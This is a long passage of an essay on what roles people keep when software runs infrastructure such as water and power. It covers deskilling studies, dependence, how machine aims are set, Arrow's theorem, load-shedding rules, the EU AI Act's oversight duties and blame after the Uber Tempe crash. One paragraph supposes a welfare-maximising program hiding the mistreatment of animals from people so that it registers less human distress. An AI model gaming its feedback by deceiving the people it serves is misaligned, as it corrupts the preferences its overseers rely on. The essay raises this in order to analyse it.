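Bainbridge warned that operators lose the skill to take over if they never use it. That loss is hard to measure because researchers need records of how the same people performed before the automation arrived and when they later worked without it. The best recent attempt comes from colonoscopy, where doctors search the bowel for growths that may turn into cancer and software can highlight suspicious spots on the video.

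*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that introduced such software. The study looked only at examinations done without AI. In the three months before the software arrived, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 percent. In the three months afterwards, their figure was 145 of 648 patients, or 22.4 percent. The drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is about a fifth of the original rate, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

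The study didn't assign doctors or patients at random, so the patients may have differed between the two periods, or the season may have had an effect. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that took years to learn. The doctors still had AI for other patients, and may simply have searched less carefully without its prompts. *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026) says it is uncertain whether the decline reflects a change in where doctors look or how well they concentrate. A reminder might restore concentration, but a lost skill would take retraining.

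A larger trial in Norway found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3 percent of examinations before AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent after losing it. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with AI, then fell to 36.3 percent without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, their final rate was no better than their starting rate, so they had neither lost skill nor learned anything lasting from the software.

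Both results are compatible with a modest loss of skill, although the studies counted different things. Among Pedersen and colleagues' experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before it, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). Some of the less experienced Norwegians did very few examinations in the last phase, one of them only 14.

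Someone who supervises a network run by software would probably lose more skill than either group. The doctors still did every examination themselves, and the software only added marks to the picture they were watching. A water worker whose software runs everything gets no practice, and might go without it for years instead of months.

Aviation gives some idea of which skills would fade first. In 2014 the psychologist Stephen Casner and his colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and turned off parts of the automation. The pilots' hand-flying skills were rusty but mostly intact. They had much more trouble keeping track of where the aircraft was without the map display, deciding what to do next, and recognising that an instrument had failed. After ten years without practice, a water worker might similarly remember how to turn a valve but not know which one needed turning.

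### The dependence argument and "The Machine Stops"

These losses add to a more general worry that people who delegate something for long enough can't take it back. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought this argument to a wide audience in a 2000 Wired essay. He quoted Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, who predicted that people would depend on machines so heavily that turning them off would amount to suicide. Joy considered Kaczynski a murderer but thought his reasoning deserved an answer.

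In the water utility, dependence on the managing program would build up through ordinary, reasonable decisions. The program saves money in its first year, so the utility stops replacing operators who retire. Within ten years the town has grown, and the program is getting more water through the old pipes than any crew could. The utility buys new valves without handwheels because they are cheaper and nobody has used the old handwheels. The council still has the legal right to switch the program off, but that right has become nominal because the taps would run dry, even though the program never resisted anyone.

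E. M. Forster imagined the end of this process in his 1909 short story "The Machine Stops". People live alone in underground rooms, where a worldwide Machine supplies air, food, music and conversation at the touch of a button. A Mending Apparatus repairs the Machine. The engineers who understood the whole system have died, and each of their successors has mastered only part of the instructions they left. The authorities have abolished the respirators that people need to visit the surface. Then the music develops faults, the bathwater begins to stink, and beds fail to appear. People complain to a committee and get used to each defect in turn, until the committee admits that the Mending Apparatus needs mending. Eventually the Machine stops and the people underground die.

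Forster's story is specific about the causes of the collapse. Everyone notices that the music is wrong, so monitoring works, but the complaints don't reach anybody able to act on them. People have delegated repair to the Machine along with operation, so when the Mending Apparatus breaks, nobody can fix it. They also can't leave, because the authorities chose to get rid of the respirators needed to go outside long before the Machine failed.

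The story tests only half of the dependence argument, though. No one in it tries to switch the Machine off, so it doesn't show what harm that would do or whether people would accept it. Forster's world also has only one Machine, with nothing outside it to help. By contrast, Spain and Portugal could draw on France and Morocco to restart their grids, and a town whose water supply fails can bring in tankers. Dependence would be most dangerous where one system, or many copies of the same software, served everybody.

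### Paying for people who can take over

The best reply to the dependence argument is that a utility can decide in advance to pay for the ability to return to manual operation. It can buy valves with handwheels, keep some spare capacity and employ people who practise running the system by hand.

On 1 June 2019 a driverless train on Yokohama's Kanazawa Seaside Line left a terminus in the wrong direction and hit the buffers, injuring 14 people. A broken wire had kept the order to reverse from reaching the motors. The line reopened three days later with drivers on board, at first with fewer trains than usual, and didn't return to automatic operation until the end of August. The company could run the trains by hand because, thirty years after the line opened, they still had controls for a driver and it still had staff who could use them.

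Grid operators already pay for a similar reserve of equipment. PJM, which runs the largest grid in the United States, spent about $70 million a year in the early 2020s on power plants that can start without outside electricity, in case the whole grid goes dark. PJM serves about 65 million people, so this comes to roughly a dollar per person. The money goes more to machinery than to people, but it shows that customers will pay for something they hope never to use.

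Practice for staff could cost a utility even less. If twenty people each spent one shift a month running part of the town's water system by hand, that would take 240 shifts a year, a little more than one full-time job. The utility would also use more electricity on those days and run a slightly higher risk of a mistake. Simulators avoid that risk, but they only let staff practice for faults that somebody has foreseen.

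The fallback can also provide a poorer service than the machines do. A crew running the water supply by hand could ignore the electricity bill and let the pressure drop in most streets, as long as it supplied the hospital, kept water in the mains for the fire service and opened standpipes for everyone else. The dependence argument is much weaker if people only have to provide this minimum service. It remains strong where even a minimum service is beyond human ability, as with balancing a grid full of small batteries second by second. In those cases, the backup has to be a simpler machine that people understand.

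The risk of neglect is a stronger objection to a reserve crew than its cost. The crew looks like waste in every year without a failure, and a good automated system may go twenty years without one. Repair work partly avoids this problem, because the utility has to pay for it anyway and it takes people out to the valves every week. Ukraine's distributors didn't need a special reserve, since the people who could close the breakers already had ordinary jobs in the field. If robots took over the repairs, a utility would have to pay separately to keep people familiar with the equipment, and it could cancel practice sessions for years before anyone discovered which skills had been lost.

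## Deciding what the machines are for

A repair crew keeps its work only while robots do it worse or cost more. People might keep the role of setting aims for longer, because their claim to it doesn't rest on skill. A program may contain far more information about pumps, rivers and prices than a town's residents have, but the residents drink the water and pay for it, so they have a reason to choose what the program should achieve.

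At a conference in 2017, the economist Patrick Francois discussed a model of economic growth in which machines take over more and more tasks but leave some to people. In *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth"*, Francois (2019) asked what people would do if machines became better than people at all of them. He concluded that most human work would consist of managing the machines.

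### Aims that go out of date

Francois imagines a future in which machines also invent, repair and improve other machines. He assumes that fail-safes would stop any machine that worked against human welfare, so his case doesn't depend on a disaster. He also accepts that some machines need little managing. For example, one that reads cancer scans has a simple aim and can learn from its successes.

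Machines that run a whole economy are harder to manage. People set the machines' aims using the knowledge and values they have at the time, and both change. Francois argues that the machines can't revise those aims because they were built to pursue them. He also takes Arrow's theorem, a result in economics, to show that people can't write down once and for all what society wants, because no such statement exists. People would have to keep finding out what the machines were doing, explaining it to one another, deciding whether they still wanted it, and redirecting the machines if they didn't.

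Suppose that in 2035 people tell the machines to maximise human welfare. The machines redesign themselves for 15 years with that aim, giving no weight to animals except where their treatment affects people. By 2050 people may want other mammals to count as much as themselves, either because they have learned more about animals' brains or because they have become richer and changed their minds. The machines may have done nothing wrong by these new values, but Francois asks how anyone would know without checking.

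One group of workers would study the machines and explain them to citizens with little technical training. Another would look for any consensus among the citizens' differing opinions. Machines would help both groups, under human guidance. Francois thought society would need these collective decisions "every single day" to steer the machines. A more inclusive society, meaning one that shared the income from the machines and the decisions about them more widely, would need more of this work, because informing millions of voters takes far more effort than informing a few owners.

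Aims can go out of date when people's values change, but new knowledge doesn't always require new aims. Engineers used to choose lead for water pipes because it bends easily and lasts. A program set to supply healthy water could find evidence that lead is poisonous and replace the pipes without anyone changing its aim. Values changed after Liverpool flooded the Welsh village of Capel Celyn in 1965 to make a reservoir, and forty years later the city council apologised. The reservoir did what its builders wanted, so checking it against their aim would have revealed no fault.

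### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Suppose three councillors have to decide who loses power first in a shortage. Ann would cut homes first, then factories, then shops. Ben would cut factories, then shops, then homes. Cara would cut shops, then homes, then factories. Two of the three would cut homes before factories, two would cut factories before shops, and two would cut shops before homes. The majority preferences form a circle, so whichever group the council cuts first, there is another group that two councillors would rather have cut before it.

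The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other procedure could do better at turning people's rankings into one collective ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions that such a procedure might have to meet:

- It works whatever rankings people happen to have.
- It always produces a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
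- If everybody prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- No single person's preferences prevail in every case.
- The collective order of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow proved that no procedure can meet all five when there are more than two options.

Francois infers that society will never have a well-defined aim to give its machines, and that people must therefore keep adjusting the aim themselves. The theorem doesn't show that people must do the adjusting, because it applies to the procedure and so limits three councillors as tightly as it limits a computer. It also holds even if nobody changes their mind, so it doesn't support the point about 2035 and 2050.

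There are also ways around the theorem, which a machine could use as easily as a council. If the councillors are choosing only how long each power cut should last, each may prefer lengths closer to their favourite. With an odd number of voters, majority voting then produces no cycles and picks the middle favourite. If the favourites are one, three and six hours, the council settles on three. Voters can also grade each option instead of ranking them, and the council can compare the options' middle grades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that discussion sometimes brings people's preferences into a more manageable pattern.

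The theorem does leave people one decision, which is the choice of procedure. Every procedure gives something up, so this choice is a value judgement, and a town has good reason not to leave it to the program. But the town might make it only once in a generation.

### People as sources of feedback

Francois is right that a machine with fixed aims can't be trusted to replace them. But a utility could program its machine to keep finding out what the town wants and to pursue that, much as civil servants carry out the policies of whichever party wins an election. People would then tell the machine what they liked, and it would adjust its own aims.

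Aybars Tuncdogan and Oguz Acar, of King's College London, predict a job of this kind in Scientific American's *AI Promises Humanity One Last Job. Helping AI Help Humanity*. They expect people to work as "human feedback providers" after AI has taken every other job. To put exactly the right amount of salt in each mouthful of a meal, for example, a machine would have to run experiments on the person eating it. They think even this job would end once machines understood people completely, because such machines could do anything a person can.

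Developers of language models already rely on human feedback. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method. People compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. A scoring program learns from these choices to predict which answers people will prefer, and the developers train the model to score well. Only a small group makes the comparisons, so the program has to generalise from that group's preferences to everybody else's.

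When those people disagree, the method has to combine their preferences. Halpern and colleagues show that, under idealised conditions, it ranks answers as a Borda count would. In a Borda count, each voter gives an option one point for every other option ranked below it. This tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. Adding a near-copy of an existing option can also change the winner.

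Suppose five people rank two plans for a power shortage, and a plan gets one point each time someone ranks it above another plan. Three people prefer to cut power to each district in turn, and two prefer to cut factories first, so taking turns wins by three points to two. Now suppose there is a third plan, which also cuts factories first but starts ten minutes later, and everyone ranks it just below the original factory plan. Taking turns gets two points from each of its three supporters, which makes six. The original factory plan gets one point from each of those three people and two from each of its own two supporters, which makes seven. It now wins, although nobody has changed their mind. Language models often produce many versions of the same answer, so this problem can arise in practice.

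A machine that learns from feedback therefore still needs a rule for handling disagreement. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) makes the same point about training language models, where developers have to choose a principled way to combine opinions because there is no single true preference to find. The need for a rule also weakens Tuncdogan and Acar's ending, because a machine that understood Ann, Ben and Cara perfectly would no longer need to ask them anything but would still have to resolve the cycle in their preferences.

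Machines that learn from feedback can also influence the preferences they measure. In Forster's story, people complained about each defect in the Machine and then got used to it. A program that learned from complaints would have counted them as satisfied. In Francois's example, a program designed to promote human welfare might detect in 2050 that the treatment of animals upset people. If it counted only human distress, it could solve the problem by hiding that treatment from them. To prevent this, people would have to tell the program that animals matter in themselves, not just report how they feel.

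Giving feedback is not always good work, even when it is paid. La Vie des idées (2025), a French online journal, discusses the sociologist Juan Sebastián Carbonell's account of underpaid "click workers", mostly in poorer countries, who label images and moderate content for AI companies. A person who compares two answers at a time may not know how the company will combine their choices with other people's. Householders who rated their water pressure every morning would be in much the same position, unless they also had a say in how the utility used their ratings.

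### Machines that run the consultation

Machines could also do the work that Francois gives to his two groups. A program could interview every adult in a town, explain the choices in terms each person understood, and summarise the answers. Francois concedes that this would be simple for machines much cleverer than people, but he objects that the machines running production would do it according to the same aims that were being reviewed.

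A town could avoid that objection by using a separate program, from a different supplier, that has nothing to do with the pumps. Francois would answer that this program also needs human guidance, because its methods could go out of date too. That is true, but guiding a program takes much less work than doing its job. People could choose the questions, read a hundred of the ten thousand interviews, and compare them with the summary.

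The choice of questions matters most. People will answer "Would you accept short power cuts in exchange for a lower bill?" differently from "Should the company save money by cutting off your power?" If the program writes the questions as well as summarising the answers, a vote on the summary may mostly reflect the program's wording.

Francois writes that the process must involve people "at certain critical points". This is easier to defend than his claim that the process would occupy most human labour, because a town could make the decision, choose the questions and do the spot checks itself, and delegate nearly everything else.

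### Whose power goes off first

Electricity shortages show how much of this work a real system needs. When demand exceeds supply and operators can't find more power, they have to disconnect some customers to protect the rest.

Much of the decision is technical. Engineers can calculate how many megawatts the grid must shed, how soon, and which circuits they can switch off separately. They can also identify customers who would make the shortage worse if they lost power. In Texas in February 2021, power cuts hit some of the gas facilities that supplied power plants. ERCOT (2026) has since approved guidelines for identifying critical gas facilities and keeping them off the circuits that operators plan to cut. A program could do all this if it were given the aim of keeping the grid running.

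These calculations don't determine which other customers should lose power. For a long shortage in Great Britain, the government's emergency code divides each local network into 18 blocks, each with about 5 percent of demand, and reserves up to another 10 percent for protected sites. *Distribution Code DCRP MP 25 06 Authority decision* (2026), from the British energy regulator Ofgem, approves a further protocol that uses the same blocks. The protocol keeps four blocks for sudden emergencies and leaves 14 for planned cuts, which follow alphabetical order on a nominal three-hour cycle.

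Suppose the grid is short by a tenth of demand. Operators have to disconnect two of the 14 blocks at a time, so a full rotation takes seven turns. If each turn lasts three hours, each block loses power for three hours in every 21.

This alphabetical order depends on a decision that equal hours are fair, even though it looks neutral. Three hours without power may be a nuisance in one house but dangerous in another where someone relies on a breathing machine. National Grid's *Rota load disconnections* lists air traffic control centres and some major hospitals with emergency departments among the sites that can apply for protection. Homes don't qualify, even if they are on the Priority Services Register, which lists customers who may need extra help.

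Other places have made different choices. According to *Load shedding*, from the Australian network company Powercor, mainly residential areas lose power first and critical customers typically lose it last. Utility Dive reports that a 2025 Texas law requires data centres and other large non-critical users to accept power cuts in an emergency. The rule covers those that connect to the high-voltage grid after 31 December 2025, according to Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation*. Choosing that date is also a value judgement, since a data centre connected in December uses power in the same way as one connected in January.

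Better machines can give people more to decide by exposing value judgements they didn't have to make before, which supports Francois's view. If a hospital shares a circuit with two thousand homes and operators can switch only the whole circuit, they have to protect the homes along with the hospital. A British proposal in NESO's *Code Administrator Consultation GC0161* (2023) would have let local networks spare protected sites during emergency power cuts "where it is technically feasible". If operators could disconnect each house separately, they could spare everyone with a breathing machine. They would then need a rule for who qualified, including whether a neighbour with a freezer full of insulin did.

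### Revising the rules, and how often

People revisit such rules only every few years. The British government published a version of its code in 2014. According to the UK government's *Electricity supply emergency code* (2026), a routine review began in 2023 and led to new guidance in April 2026. The protocol with the 14 blocks took less time, 21 months from proposal to effect. Ofgem's *GC0176 Grid Code and DCRP/MP/25/06 Distribution Code proposed changes* shows that the national system operator proposed it in November 2024 and that it took effect in August 2026.

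A new rule can also create work sooner than lawmakers expect. Texas passed its law on large users in 2025, and by July 2026 the state's regulator had to decide how it applied to a data centre with its own power plant next door. White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* reports that the regulator refused to cap emergency cuts to the data centre's power at that plant's capacity. A program could have listed the possible readings of the law, but choosing one determined how much power the data centre might lose.

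The people who run the system have more frequent work. Somebody has to assess applications for protected status, and the system operator draws up a rota for each shortage. New Zealand's electricity industry has rehearsed a major emergency every year since 2022, after a power cut hit more than 34,000 households in August 2021, according to the Electricity Authority's *Industry Exercise 2025 report*. But machines could do most of the rota planning and much of the application processing once people had set the criteria.

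Setting aims could be day-to-day work for some staff even if each question came up rarely, because a network has many rules to review. They cover prices, river levels, noise, privacy and which streets to dig up first. If a town had 200 such rules and reviewed each every five years, its staff would prepare 40 reviews a year, or nearly one a week.

The town's method of deciding would determine whether this was also day-to-day work for everyone else. If 50,000 adults each spent half an hour on every one of the 40 questions, they would spend a million hours a year in total, or 20 hours each. A panel of 50 people chosen by lot would spend 20,000 hours if each member gave every question ten hours, and a company board of eight would spend 320 if each member gave every question one hour. These figures are invented, but they illustrate Francois's point that inclusiveness determines the amount of work.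 Even in the most inclusive version, though, an ordinary citizen would spend less than half an hour a week on it.

Revising decisions more often isn't always better. A factory that might lose its protection at any weekly vote can't plan its backup supply, and a hospital shouldn't have to campaign for power every winter. People can reasonably leave a question alone for five years, as long as they can reopen it early if something goes wrong.

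### The Culture

Iain M. Banks's 1994 essay *A few notes on The Culture* describes the civilisation in his science fiction novels, where machines run everything and people still vote. About thirty trillion people live there, mostly in enormous artificial habitats. A machine called a Hub, often a Mind (an AI far more capable than any person), runs or helps to run each habitat's transport, manufacturing and maintenance. Human labour has become "indistinguishable from play, or a hobby".

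Anyone may propose a ballot on any issue at any time, and every citizen has one vote. When an issue concerns only part of a habitat, everyone who can reasonably claim to be affected may vote, including machines. The Hub or another supervisory machine usually carries out and monitors the result. People take turns as liaison officers, but they have no real executive power. Banks describes the levers of power as widely distributed and "very short".

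The largest ballot was on whether to go to war with a rival civilisation, the Idirans. Ships and habitats voted separately, and the minority who opposed the war declared themselves neutral and split off. Banks thought such independence was easier in space, where a habitat has to be nearly self-sufficient. A district that loses a vote about its town's water can't split off in the same way, because it depends on the shared supply.

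*The Culture*, a summary of the novels, gives citizens a smaller part. In its account, major decisions usually rest on a consensus among the Minds and, "if appropriate", the citizens, though the war vote was an exception. It is unclear whether any of these votes would bind machines so much more capable than the voters.

Someone in the Culture who cared about local ballots could vote regularly, but most citizens would probably vote only occasionally. A liaison officer has a regular task while on duty, but little influence on the outcome. Neither voting nor liaison work is a paid job in a society where people already have whatever they need.

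Banks thought people hate to feel useless almost as much as they hate to feel exploited, so his fictional society, the Culture, can adjust how much supervision its factories need to match the number of people who want to supervise. A water utility could do the same by leaving a few controllers for volunteers to run. That would give the volunteers something to do each day, but the utility would be providing the work for their sake, and the water would flow just as well without them.

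The essay has no clear equivalent of Francois's first group of workers, who find out what the machines are doing and explain it to everyone else. The Hub that carries out a decision usually also monitors the result. Citizens who vote for a larger park can visit it to check that the work was done, but if they vote to change how the Hub shares out power in an emergency, they may have to rely on the Hub's own reports until there is an outage.

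## Answering for the outcome: roles that the law requires

After an outage, people want to know who is to blame. A person can answer for the results without watching the machines, understanding them or being able to stop them, which makes this role different from the others.

A person is answerable for an outcome if others can demand an explanation and impose a penalty, such as damages, dismissal, loss of a licence or prison. Control is the ability to change the outcome. In June 2020 Bill Johnson, chief executive of the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), pleaded guilty in court on its behalf to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter. One of its power lines had started the Camp Fire in November 2018, about six months before he took the job. Johnson faced no punishment himself, but he had to answer in public for deaths he couldn't have prevented. Conversely, an engineer who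 picks the default settings in a control program can affect thousands of homes without anyone outside her company knowing her name.

### The argument from responsibility

The need for somebody to blame might keep people in a fully delegated network even if machines did everything else better. The argument has five steps:

1. When infrastructure fails badly, the law and the public will insist that somebody answers for it.
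2. A machine can't answer for it, because it owns nothing, holds no licence and has nothing to fear from prison.
3. So a person has to answer.
4. It is unjust to hold people answerable for something they couldn't influence.
5. So somebody must keep enough influence over the machines to answer for them fairly.

People will almost certainly want someone to answer for the outcome. Technology companies already try to meet that demand by promising that people will stay involved, and Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (2025) collects these assurances. Axios adds that the promise could prove temporary as AI improves.

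Under current law, machines can't be held legally responsible for outcomes. Legislators could change that, but fining a pump controller through its own bank account would mostly be an indirect way of fining its owner.

The argument is weaker where it moves from the claim that a machine can't answer for the outcome to the claim that a person must, because a company can answer too. The point about justice also concerns only what ought to happen, and a court can still punish someone who had very little influence. Even if every step held, people might not have much day-to-day work. One director who could shut the system down and reviewed its safety record every few months could arguably be enough.

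### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed this requirement. The institute's *Article 14* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses the act lists as high-risk, which include infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

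Under the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the supplier must deliver a high-risk system in a form that enables the people overseeing it, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
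- intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The organisation that uses the system must then assign people with the competence, training and authority to oversee it, as Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* explains. Article 14 requires people to approve a system's decisions in advance only when the system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features. In that case, at least two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. European legislators chose not to require such confirmation for systems that run water or electricity supplies.

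These duties may not apply to much of the AI in a utility, because they cover only "safety components". ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* defines these as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property but "are not necessary in order for the system to function". *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the law firm McCann FitzGerald's summary of draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026, adds that the utility's government must have designated it as critical. Systems that only improve performance, efficiency or cost aren't covered.

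The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* classes an AI pressure sensor in a water network and a system that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk, but not a program that forecasts electricity demand to optimise the grid. The distinction is sometimes hard to follow. For example, a program that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions such as shutdowns, but not if it only gives an operator more to consider.

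A managing program in the town's water utility that only chose the cheapest mix of pumps would probably fall outside Article 14. But if one of the controllers under it kept the mains from bursting, the managing program could count as high-risk too, because the draft includes systems that supervise other systems with a safety function. The rules could therefore apply to a worker two steps from direct control.

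McCann FitzGerald notes that high-risk systems already in use before 2 December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030. A private utility that installed its managing program in November 2027 might run it for years without any duty under Article 14.

North American grid operators have had to employ qualified people for much longer. NERC's *Operating Personnel Credentials* requires the organisations that balance the grid and run its transmission lines to staff every real-time operating position that performs reliability-related tasks with someone who holds a valid NERC certificate. The certificate for reliability coordinators, who oversee the widest areas, covers eight subjects, including balancing supply and demand, voltage, protection equipment and emergencies. An uncertified person can perform the tasks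 only under the direct supervision of a certified operator at the same position, who has "ultimate responsibility" for those tasks. Failing to staff a position this way is a violation of the highest severity. Alberta will apply a similar standard from July 2029, according to AESO's *Operating Personnel Credentials*.

NERC's standard specifies what an operator must know. It doesn't specify how much she must decide, so the standard allows a company to let software choose every action while a certified operator sits at the desk. It also doesn't set the number of positions, so a company that found a way to run the grid with fewer would need fewer certified people.

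Operators need training to deal with automation that malfunctions. In the North American blackout of August 2003, alarm software in an Ohio control room failed and the operators didn't realise it. The blackout task force urged NERC to have operators trained to recognise and respond to "abnormal automation system activity", according to FERC, the US energy regulator. NERC's *Operations Personnel Training* requires grid organisations to develop their training programmes systematically.

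The most detailed advice on AI in control rooms is voluntary. The US cybersecurity agency CISA published it in December 2025 with other American agencies and their counterparts in six other countries. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, and not to let language models make safety decisions.

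CISA advises that staff be able to check an AI system's output against something else, such as a second sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses, and know what to do if the output is wrong. They should also be able to bypass the AI and return to manual control or older automation. Where AI rewrites the rules that control the equipment, engineers should build in points where a person has to intervene. CISA also recommends logging the AI's actions under an identity separate from any human user's. Otherwise, investigators might be unable to tell whether a person or a program opened a valve.

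CISA and its partners state that "humans are responsible for functional safety", meaning the physical safety of people and property. But only NERC's standard requires a qualified person in a control-room position, and it is the least specific about what that person should do.

### Green's criticism of human oversight

These rules assume that people can oversee a machine if they have the right training, information and authority. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies and found little evidence for that assumption. Twenty of the policies restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Most of his examples come from courts, welfare offices and police departments.

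An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone approve them all. Giving that person real discretion doesn't reliably help, because people often follow bad advice and override good advice. Police officers in London thought a facial recognition system's matches were right about three times as often as they were. American judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial. Explaining how a program reached its answer sometimes leads people to trust wrong answers more. Article 14 requires suppliers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, but Green cites research showing that training reduces this bias without eliminating it.

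His other criticism is that ineffective oversight makes a bad system look acceptable. A utility that wouldn't trust a program to run alone might install it because a worker will check it. If she can't check it properly, the program is still unreliable, but the town wrongly believes it is safe. When the program fails, managers and the supplier can blame her.

Green proposes "institutional oversight" instead. Before adopting a program for important decisions, an agency would have to justify using it at all and show by experiment that people could oversee it in the way proposed. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan.

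Green argues that the right role for people depends on how trustworthy the program has proved and how much individual judgement the decision needs. Scheduling pumps needs little, so a well-tested program could do it mostly by itself, and too much human involvement might make the results worse. People should normally keep decisions that need a lot of individual judgement, such as whether a sick householder outside the usual categories should keep her power. Green's remedy would remove some overseers but create work for the people who run the trials and the public review.

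Later research mostly supports him. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Working together tended to reduce performance when the AI was better at the task than the person, and to improve it when the person was better. But some forms of oversight work. For example, the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment responded to a check that had visibly failed.

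This evidence comes mainly from people judging one answer at a time, and a control room may be different. It supports Green's demand for trials in the actual setting more than any general rule about whether to keep people. Nobody can yet test how well Article 14 works for infrastructure, because its duties haven't taken effect.

### The moral crumple zone and the Tempe crash

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines who was blamed for several well-known accidents involving automated systems. The term comes from the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator", according to the definition quoted by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers who work in industry. The operator takes most of the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent.

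On the night of 18 March 2018, a car that Uber was using to test self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the software made a mistake.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a crash was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait another second before acting, to avoid braking for false alarms, so the warning sounded only 0.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had also disabled the car's original emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, and had cut the staff in each test car from two people to one.

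The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by a television show streaming on her phone. It also criticised Uber's risk assessment, supervision of test drivers and lack of measures against complacency, along with Arizona's weak oversight. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber with a crime. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

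The outcome in the criminal courts looks much like a moral crumple zone, since only the nearest operator had to answer for the crash there. But Vasquez had some power to prevent it. At about 43 mph, the car covered more than 100 metres in 5.6 seconds, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or lessen the impact. A driver who waited for the warning would have had about 4 metres in which to react. To prevent the crash, Vasquez had to keep watching a car that usually drove itself. The vigilance experiments suggest people do this badly, though streaming a show on the job is still worse than a lapse of attention.

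So Vasquez was to blame, but so was Uber. The company chose the one-second delay and the single driver, and its managers rarely looked at the camera footage that would have shown what drivers were doing. Uber did face some consequences. Arizona's governor suspended its testing eight days after the crash, and the company settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks.

A worker responsible for an automated water system could be in a worse position than Vasquez, who could see the road without the software's help. The water worker may have only the readings shown by the program running the system. If her name is on the shift log, she may still be the first person investigators and journalists ask about.

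### Companies and insurers instead of supervisors

A town could avoid the moral crumple zone by making the company answer for everything its machines do. Many countries already do this for nuclear power. A plant's operator is liable for an accident whether or not it was at fault, and it must have insurance or other funds to pay claims. Victims don't have to prove that any engineer made a mistake.

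Britain is applying the same idea to cars. Under a 2018 law, if an insured automated car causes a crash while driving itself, the insurer pays the victims. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company answerable for how its authorised self-driving system behaves. Prosecutors generally can't charge the person in the driver's seat with driving offences for how the car drives while the system is in control. Once the act is fully in force, a driver in Vasquez's position, in an authorised car, would face a much lower risk of prosecution.

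A liable company might still hire people to supervise its machines if that saved it money. Suppose a utility needs five workers to cover one desk around the clock, at a total cost of $500,000 a year. The utility has a 2 percent chance of a serious failure each year, and the workers would prevent a fifth of such failures. If a failure costs the utility $10 million, the workers save it an average of $40,000 a year, so it won't hire them. If a failure costs $1 billion, the average saving is $4 million a year, far more than the workers cost.

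Relying on companies has a flaw, which the same invented figures illustrate. If the utility has only $50 million, it can't lose more than that, however much damage it does. The workers then save it an average of only $200,000, so it won't hire them even when a failure would cost the town $1 billion. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. As an indication of scale, PG&E faced about $30 billion in potential wildfire liabilities when it filed for bankruptcy in January 2019.

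Compulsory insurance can correct the flaw if it covers the full damage, because the insurer then has a reason to demand precautions. The insurer might demand a human supervisor, but it would accept a better alarm if that prevented more claims for the same money. Making companies and insurers pay for damage therefore protects supervisors' jobs only while supervisors prevent claims at least as cheaply as the alternatives.

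Money also doesn't satisfy everyone. PG&E was fined about $3.5 million, the legal maximum, for starting the fire and for the 84 deaths, and nobody went to prison. A legislature that wanted to punish individuals could make directors criminally liable for running an unsafe system. Directors would then have good reason to study the system before approving it, but they wouldn't need to watch it at night.

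### Investigation, certification and daily work

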